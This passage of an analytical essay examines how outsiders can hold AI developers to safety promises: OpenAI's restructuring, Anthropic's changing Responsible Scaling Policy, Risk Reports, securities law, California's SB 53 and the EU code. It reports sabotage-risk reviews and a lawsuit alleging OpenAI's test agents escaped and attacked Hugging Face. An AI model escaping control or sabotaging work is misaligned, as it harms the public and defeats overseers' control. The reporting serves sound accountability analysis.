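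The report card's accusation that OpenAI has a pattern of self-dealing is harder to assess. It cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director held shares. The contract alone does not break the term on conflicts of interest. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI's policy requires and whether the people with shares took part in the decision, and OpenAI has declined to release that policy in the past. The report card also states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the safety committee proper staff and resources, but the memorandum contains no such term. The closest term is the PBC's general duty to provide the Foundation with the staff and services it reasonably needs.

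OpenAI says it has kept its legal promises. Five months before the agreement, OpenAI (2025) defended its plans in a letter to Bonta, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". After the trial, Savitt described OpenAI as a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization".

### Do different structures lead to different conduct?

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to lose their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift* takes its title from their theory, which assumes that shareholders would like the company to behave well but feel responsible only for results they can affect.

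Suppose a million people each own one share worth $100. A bidder offers each of them $110 because it plans to save money by polluting a river, which would cause $50 million of damage. A person deciding for everyone would probably reject a $10 million gain that caused that much damage. But a single shareholder's decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, so each of them takes the extra $10 and the bidder gets the company. A board that foresees this may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep its job.

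Hart and Zingales suggest protecting the board from shareholders, for instance with a controlling foundation or special voting shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have done roughly this. *Amoral Drift* argues that it will not be enough, because staff and suppliers with large stakes in an AI company's profits can put as much pressure on a board as shareholders can. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but when it did, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing power. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone.

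This episode is good evidence that a board's legal powers can be of little use when the company cannot function without the people who oppose the board. It is weaker evidence that employees opposed the board for profit, since some may have trusted Altman, or believed that the board had acted carelessly and would damage the mission.

In a November 2026 report published by the AI Now Institute, Lévesque compares Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary company, with OpenAI, whose structure has been changing, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. Lévesque attributes this largely to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces them to keep raising money.

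The companies' usual defence starts from the same cost. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. On this view, raising money serves the mission, because a developer that falls behind cannot make the most capable models safe. The argument has some force, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether a company still makes money to serve its mission.

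More telling evidence would be a decision in which a company's structure made it give up money that an ordinary company would have kept. OpenAI says it paused its most capable models in September 2026 at a real competitive disadvantage. That might be an example, though outsiders cannot measure the disadvantage or tell whether the Foundation influenced the decision. Comparing leading companies may also make structure seem less important than it is, because a developer whose trust or foundation made it turn down so much money that it fell behind would not be among the leaders.

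Evidence from other industries is a little more encouraging. Four decades after his original argument, Hansmann worked with Steen Thomsen to study companies owned by foundations. These are more common in Europe and include the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Amoral Drift* reports that they have been relatively profitable and that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help preserve the mission.

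Outsiders can check how separate two boards are by counting the directors they share. California could have asked for a majority of directors who serve only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would have been as easy to check as the majority it did ask for. Such directors would know less about the business and depend on its managers for information, so they might make worse decisions. But they would owe nothing to the PBC's investors, and outsiders could establish that from a list of names.

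## Promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous

Some AI developers have made conditional commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have protection Y in place or stop". These are meant to settle in advance what a company must do if a model turns out to be dangerous, while ownership rules settle only who makes the decisions. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen if it does.

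Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop.

### How the 2023 promise worked

Anthropic named capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as the ability to help someone create a biological weapon. A model that crossed one of these capability thresholds would need a stricter set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, as well as stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and release until they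 were.

Anthropic was the judge at every step.

| Step | What Anthropic promised | What Anthropic decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | To name the capabilities that call for stronger protection | Which capabilities count, and how to define them |
| Test | To test its models regularly | Which tests to use, and how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities |
| Verdict | To act if a model crosses a threshold | Whether an ambiguous result counts as crossing |
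| Protection | To put the matching safeguards in place | What they must include, and whether they work |
| Pause | To stop if the safeguards are missing | When a pause begins and when it can end |

The policy was still far more precise than a promise of broad benefit, because outsiders could read the thresholds and many of the safeguards. But they could not test an unreleased model, and they might mistake a pause for an ordinary gap between releases.

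Precise rules did bring small failures to light. Anthropic (2026) lists several from the first year in its online log of changes to the policy. The company finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also loosened some of the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement. It had reasons for these changes, since rushing made the tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. Still, a company that can amend its own rules can end a breach by loosening the rule it broke.

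The promise also seems to have changed what Anthropic did. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to develop better classifiers, and that it added safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025. This is good evidence that a conditional commitment can work when the developer can meet it at a reasonable cost, as Anthropic could with ASL-3. It does not show what Anthropic would have done if the only alternative had been a long pause.

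### Why a company might not declare a threshold crossed

Suppose a pause would cost a developer $3 billion. If the developer instead hides that a model has crossed a threshold, there is a one-in-ten chance that outsiders will find out, which would cost it $10 billion in lost trust. Hiding the crossing therefore costs $1 billion on average, so a developer that cared only about money would never declare a threshold crossed.

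A more conscientious developer would also count the harm that the model might do without stronger protections. If it values that harm at $3 billion, hiding a crossing costs it $4 billion, and it will pause if it is certain that the model is dangerous. But if its tests leave it only 60 per cent sure, saying nothing costs an average of 0.6 × 4 = $2.4 billion, which is less than the $3 billion cost of pausing. The developer would have to be more than 75 per cent sure before declaring a crossing, so it has a reason to interpret ambiguous results as below the threshold.

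If declaring a threshold crossed led only to an extra report costing $0.2 billion, the developer would declare once it was 20 per cent sure the model had crossed it, because avoiding a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 billion is worth $0.2 billion. The harm would no longer affect its choice, because publishing a report does not prevent the harm. Dropping the pause can therefore make a developer more honest about a dangerous model but less likely to hold the model back.

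Real tests are often ambiguous. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

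The threshold for automating AI research raised the same problem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the pause promise, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to its log, Anthropic admitted that it had become difficult to rule out that the model could do the job, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders could not tell whether the decision reflected the evidence or Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic did, however, publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which partly met what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

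### Exceptions and rewrites

A developer that declares a threshold crossed can still avoid pausing if its policy contains an exception. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's exception grew. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. With several developers close together and no shared rules, that condition could easily be met. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional.

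A developer can also change the policy itself. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 and first had to meet that level's security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, and may well be right, that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards.

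A developer's power to rewrite its policy limits what a promise to pause can achieve. If a pause would cost $3 billion and rewriting the policy would cost $1 billion in lost trust, the developer will rewrite it. The promise holds only when keeping it is cheaper than changing it, so it is weakest when pausing is expensive. However, outsiders can still compare two versions of the policy and identify the day a promise was removed.

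### What version 3.0 took away and added

Anthropic changed its pause promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer commits the company to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors do. Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It moved harder measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them alone. It covers its legal duties in separate documents.

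Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic promises to delay until it has matched those measures.

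Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, which is having careless rivals close behind. Both also require it to assess other companies' private work, much as OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival did. If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

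In return, Anthropic promised more information. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. These reports must also cover models it uses only internally if it decides they pose significant extra risks. It will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

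Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out goals that the company describes as public but not binding. It keeps old roadmaps online and promises to report any goals it misses, which should make it harder for a goal to disappear, as almost a third of companies' emissions targets for 2020 did. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two goals, to launch ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention, but outsiders could not check either claim.

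Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot properly assess the report's conclusions. The company's own executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether it has removed that much. The rules for choosing a reviewer are stricter and exclude any organisation that has a financial interest in Anthropic or depends on it entirely for revenue.

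### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every version. Four appeared between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more within 19 weeks in 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets thresholds and safeguards, with a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research, makes rules for tests and safeguards less specific, and broadens the exception |
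| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds one for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause, and adds Risk Reports and the roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
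| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold and reduces how many staff must see full Risk Reports |

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the Trust a say over reviewers, and version 3.4 also requires it to disclose each redaction in a public report. But Anthropic has narrowed its promise about who will see the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It cites the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change matters because Anthropic relies partly on employees who see the full reports to object if the public version leaves out too much.

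The AI research threshold has changed most often, and it matters more than the others because it triggers both the mandatory outside review and the remaining promises to delay. Under version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

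If AI tools double the pace of research while other obstacles halve it, the overall pace is unchanged and the second test is not met, even though AI is contributing as much as all other factors combined. Anthropic's reason is that progress might continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision may be an improvement, but outsiders do not have the figures to tell whether one of Anthropic's models would have crossed an earlier version.

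### Was the pause ever a commitment?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The old policy also seemed to require some protections that no single company can provide. The think tank RAND says it is not currently possible to meet the strictest security standard that Anthropic considered, which is designed to stop the most capable state hackers. The old thresholds also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that its models had not crossed them.

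Karnofsky adds that he always expected conditional commitments to work mainly by preparing the way for regulation. He had publicly recommended escape clauses, and he thinks a completely new kind of policy was bound to change fundamentally. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, replies that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment. If Anthropic's leaders can remove the pause whenever they think pausing is a bad idea, the company will pause only when they think it is a good idea, which would have been true without any policy. He thinks Anthropic should have presented the policy as a statement of its current intentions. Instead, he says, its employees told him more than a dozen times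 that the policy bound the company.

Karnofsky has responded that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and who made important decisions because of it. Private assurances are hard for either side to use as evidence, because the people who heard them can rarely prove to others what was said.

Habryka is right that the policy could not make Anthropic do something its leaders had firmly decided against. But a public promise can influence a company if changing it is embarrassing, and the ASL-3 safeguards suggest that this one did. His objection is strongest for the promise to pause, because pausing might have hurt Anthropic far more than the embarrassment of dropping that promise.

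Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends releasing the model would attract much less attention. They were less worried than other critics, partly because they already doubted Anthropic would ever pause.

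In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the danger from everyone else's. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open. And they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. An auditor could check either fairly easily.

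Anthropic could also have kept the pause and made it harder to remove. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so Anthropic could have required the Trust's consent, or a year's notice before weakening any promise. That would partly meet Habryka's objection but not Karnofsky's, since he thinks a developer that pauses alone might do harm.

### The statement of November 2026

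The dispute reached a wider audience when Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety and published on 18 November 2026, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the statement appeared a day before trading in the shares began, and that the dropped pause commitments were among the organisers' main charges.

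The statement says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The pledges are clearly weaker, but "quietly" is hard to defend for the largest change, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. The word fits the earlier exception better, because Anthropic broadened that exception in a document many people still read as an unconditional promise.

Anthropic had defended dropping its promise to pause when it published version 3.0. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", Fortune (2026) reported. This addresses the criticism about pausing, but not the complaint that Anthropic gained staff and goodwill from a promise it later withdrew.

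Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January, at least six weeks later, so that it could improve security first. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has said that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it had not promised to. This delay may be an example, which would show that a company can slow down without a binding promise.

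Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay, because they do not know when training would otherwise have started. News reports also differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which outsiders could observe much more easily. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors apparently did not see the delay as a great sacrifice, although share prices can move for other reasons.

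### Can outsiders check more than before?

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published with version 3.0, is an early test of whether more information can make up for weaker promises. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section with access to unpublished material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim.

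That judgment concerns Anthropic's argument, and the risk itself could still be very low. But it is public criticism from a well-informed outsider, which the 2023 promise of a pause did not by itself provide. METR (2026) also published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. METR acted as a forum in Bovens's sense because it could question the company and judge its answers, although the only consequence it could impose was bad publicity.

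Anthropic did not have to arrange this review, because it had not judged its models highly capable. Version 3.0 made risk reports regular, but one had already appeared under the old policy. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a practice report on the risk that Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions, together with a review by METR. METR also reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

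Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its models now score near the top of its best tests. METR had described the February report as arguing that the risk from automated research was very low. If the commentary and METR are both right, Anthropic raised that rating between the two reports, possibly because of METR's review.

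The commentary also mentions that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. The classifiers are part of ASL-3, which Anthropic has promised to maintain. The gap must have opened by September 2025, when the promise to pause was still in force. That promise could not help, because a company pauses only if it knows a protection is missing. Outsiders learned of the gap because Anthropic told them, and they have no way to know whether there are other gaps.

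Outsiders can therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning more closely than before, but they have fewer promises to hold it to and still depend on the company for most of the evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. The mandatory review begins only when Anthropic declares one of its own models highly capable, a milder form of the weakness that affected the pause. Anthropic could remove that weakness by promising an outside review of every Risk Report, or of one a year on a fixed date. Outsiders would then notice a missing review without knowing anything about the model.

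## When the law can test what a company says about safety

A company can usually weaken a voluntary safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law, but it may well break the law if it says something false about its safety. American law has long penalised businesses that deceive customers or investors, and since January 2026 California has also required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. These laws provide a judge and a penalty, which most AI pledges lack, but they work best on statements specific enough to be shown false.

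### Specific claims and puffery

American courts distinguish claims that someone could prove false from "puffery", which is praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. For example, "the best coffee in town" is puffery, but a laboratory could disprove "grown without pesticides" by testing the beans.

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI quotes both kinds of statement. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint cites the company's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and its advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". A court could hear evidence about whether the protections were always on, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission.

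Two decisions by the federal appeals court in New York show how much wording matters. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after the government barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans for serious compliance failures. Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for following the rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. The court rejected the claim because it thought no reasonable investor would rely on such generic statements.

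In *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the same court had let investors sue a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar had described its pollution control equipment and said that environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day, but had not said that these measures were failing to prevent serious pollution. Both companies had assured investors that they had systems for obeying the law, but investors could sue only JinkoSolar, which had described its systems in detail.

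AI developers can reduce their legal risk by keeping their safety claims vague. Saying "A monitor reviews every action our models take during testing" carries a good deal of risk if the monitor was off for a week, while saying "We take safety extremely seriously" carries almost none, however little the company does. In the detection model, the detection rate is zero for a statement that a court treats as puffery, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no reason to live up to it.

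### What a stock-market listing changes

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, which describes its business, finances and main risks. People who buy the shares can sue if the document contains a false statement about something important, or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company knew the document was false or misleading. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. Investors who sue over most of the company's later statements must show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

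Anthropic took on this liability when it sold shares in November 2026. Investors can test its reported operating loss in court, and they could also test its safety claims, depending on how it worded them. In August, Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. Suppose its registration statement said that the classifiers screened every request for help with biological weapons. If a similar gap existed when the company sold its shares, that claim would be false, and not knowing about the gap would be no defense. A statement that the company was "committed to responsible development" would not carry this risk.

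Listed companies have to describe the main risks to their business, so they cannot say nothing. They also risk liability if they present a past event as a mere possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned them about security problems in general terms without mentioning that it had already found a flaw that exposed users' data. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could mislead investors by warning that its models "could" escape from a test environment when they already had.

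Securities law compensates investors for money they lost on their shares. If a developer lied about its safeguards and the public suffered while the share price rose, investors would have little to sue over and the public could not use these rules. A stock market listing mainly helps other outsiders indirectly, by requiring the company to disclose more and giving investors' lawyers a reason to look for false statements.

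### How California's SB 53 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) makes a developer's own safety framework legally binding. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

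The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not address most of what a promise of broad benefit covers, such as who gains or loses from AI.

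A large developer must first write a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The framework must cover what thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to safety incidents and makes sure staff follow the framework. The remaining subjects are the risks of using its models internally, how it draws on recognised standards, and what would lead it to update the document.

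The developer must then publish the framework and comply with it. Several further duties have deadlines.

| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year | The public sees any new version |
| Publish a materially changed framework and a justification | Within 30 days of the change | The public |
| Publish a report on a new frontier model, including its risk assessments and their results | By the day of release | The public, apart from redactions |
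| Summarise the risks of using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services or, in urgent cases, another suitable authority |

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

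The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 12 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so an outsider who notices a breach has to persuade that office to act.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the approach "very light-touch" and lists the concessions legislators had made to opponents. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped requirements that developers publish their assessments of models they use only internally and undergo annual outside audits of whether they follow their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, once there were enough auditors.

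### Does the law reward vague frameworks and silence?

Under SB 53, each specific commitment in a developer's framework is one it could later violate. In the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. A developer that did the same under a framework covered by the law could face a penalty. A competitor that had promised to test "at appropriate intervals" would face none, even if it tested half as often.

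ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, goes further in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, arguing that the law would let a company say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also escape a commitment by publishing a new policy without it. SB 53 requires a justification for the change but sets no standard for judging it. Because a developer has 30 days to publish a change, outsiders could spend a month comparing its conduct with a framework it has already replaced.

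The ban on false statements creates a similar problem. An executive who tells an interviewer that a model is safe risks a penalty if the statement turns out to be misleading, and can avoid that risk by declining to answer. The good-faith exception reduces the risk, but a cautious lawyer might still advise saying less.

Supporters can reply that the required contents limit how much a developer can leave out. A framework that never mentions thresholds does not comply, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for publishing it. A large developer must also summarise its assessments and their results when it releases a frontier model. Weak answers are easier to notice because every company addresses the same ten subjects. If four developers describe how outside experts test their models and a fifth writes that it "may consult third parties where useful", a journalist can compare the five answers.

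This reply is convincing about silence but less so about vagueness, because SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach but sets no standard for how good it has to be. The reply also applies only to released models. Developers report to the state in confidence on the risks of models they use internally, so the public may learn nothing about a company's most dangerous system. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 reportedly fell below the law's threshold, so it may not cover them.

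### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. ARI notes that the bill would have required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* gives the bill's maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53, with lower penalties and no ban on risky releases. New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and will have an office to oversee developers.

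The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2025, with EU enforcement a year later |
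| Main reader of the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Required level of safety | None | None | The company sets limits on acceptable risk and must not proceed if a model exceeds them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |

The EU code comes closest to turning a conditional commitment into law, because signatories must define tiers of risk and say which ones they consider unacceptable. They must all assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The penalties are also on a different scale, since a fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

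However, the public sees less under the EU code, because companies give their full frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. Brookings considers California more aggressive on this point. A regulator with the full document can ask better questions than a journalist with a summary, but the journalist cannot tell whether the regulator has asked them.

Congress could still override the American state laws but had not done so by mid-November 2026. SB 53 explicitly gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress but had not passed, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The Trump administration has used an executive order to try to discourage states from regulating AI, but an order cannot repeal a state law. ARI warns against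 making SB 53 the federal standard, because California's legislature can probably update its law if needed, while updating a federal law can take years.

### Separate documents for safety and for compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a framework that the law requires, separate from their better-known safety policies. OpenAI's required framework is the Frontier Governance Framework, and its better-known policy is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's required framework is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and the company describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

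A company may have sensible reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from the document the law requires. The legal document has to follow a regulator's list of topics, and the company may want to try more ambitious ideas in a policy that it can revise when they fail. If every sentence of the voluntary policy could lead to a fine, the company would probably write a more cautious one. But outsiders may read the voluntary policy and assume that the law enforces it, when the company intends to be bound only by the legal document.

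Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires may protect companies less than they hope. The law defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so an attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework. No court has settled this. The law's ban on misleading statements also applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

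In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's two frameworks are central to the accusation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories. The EU code names the same four categories. But OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers.

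OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had published assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks "critical", the highest level. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said its newer framework explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by reading the reports, but it is less clear whether that breaks the law. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to summarise the results of assessments it makes under its framework. So if the three models are frontier models under the law, OpenAI seems to have either skipped an assessment or left out its results. Its best defence is probably that the Preparedness Framework's ratings give the same information in another form.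 That defence could work for cyberattacks and weapons, but according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

Little money is at stake. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if each of the three reports is one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers counts separately. Still, the Midas Project could point to a written promise, three dated documents and a law that makes the promise binding, which is more evidence than critics of OpenAI's mission have ever had. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI could therefore avoid a repeat of the dispute by publishing tiers for its next model, or by removing them from its framework.

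### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company. The case concerns AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing. In July, they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions.

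The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered its customers and the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly gave assurances about how it tested its models.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California alleges |
|---|---|
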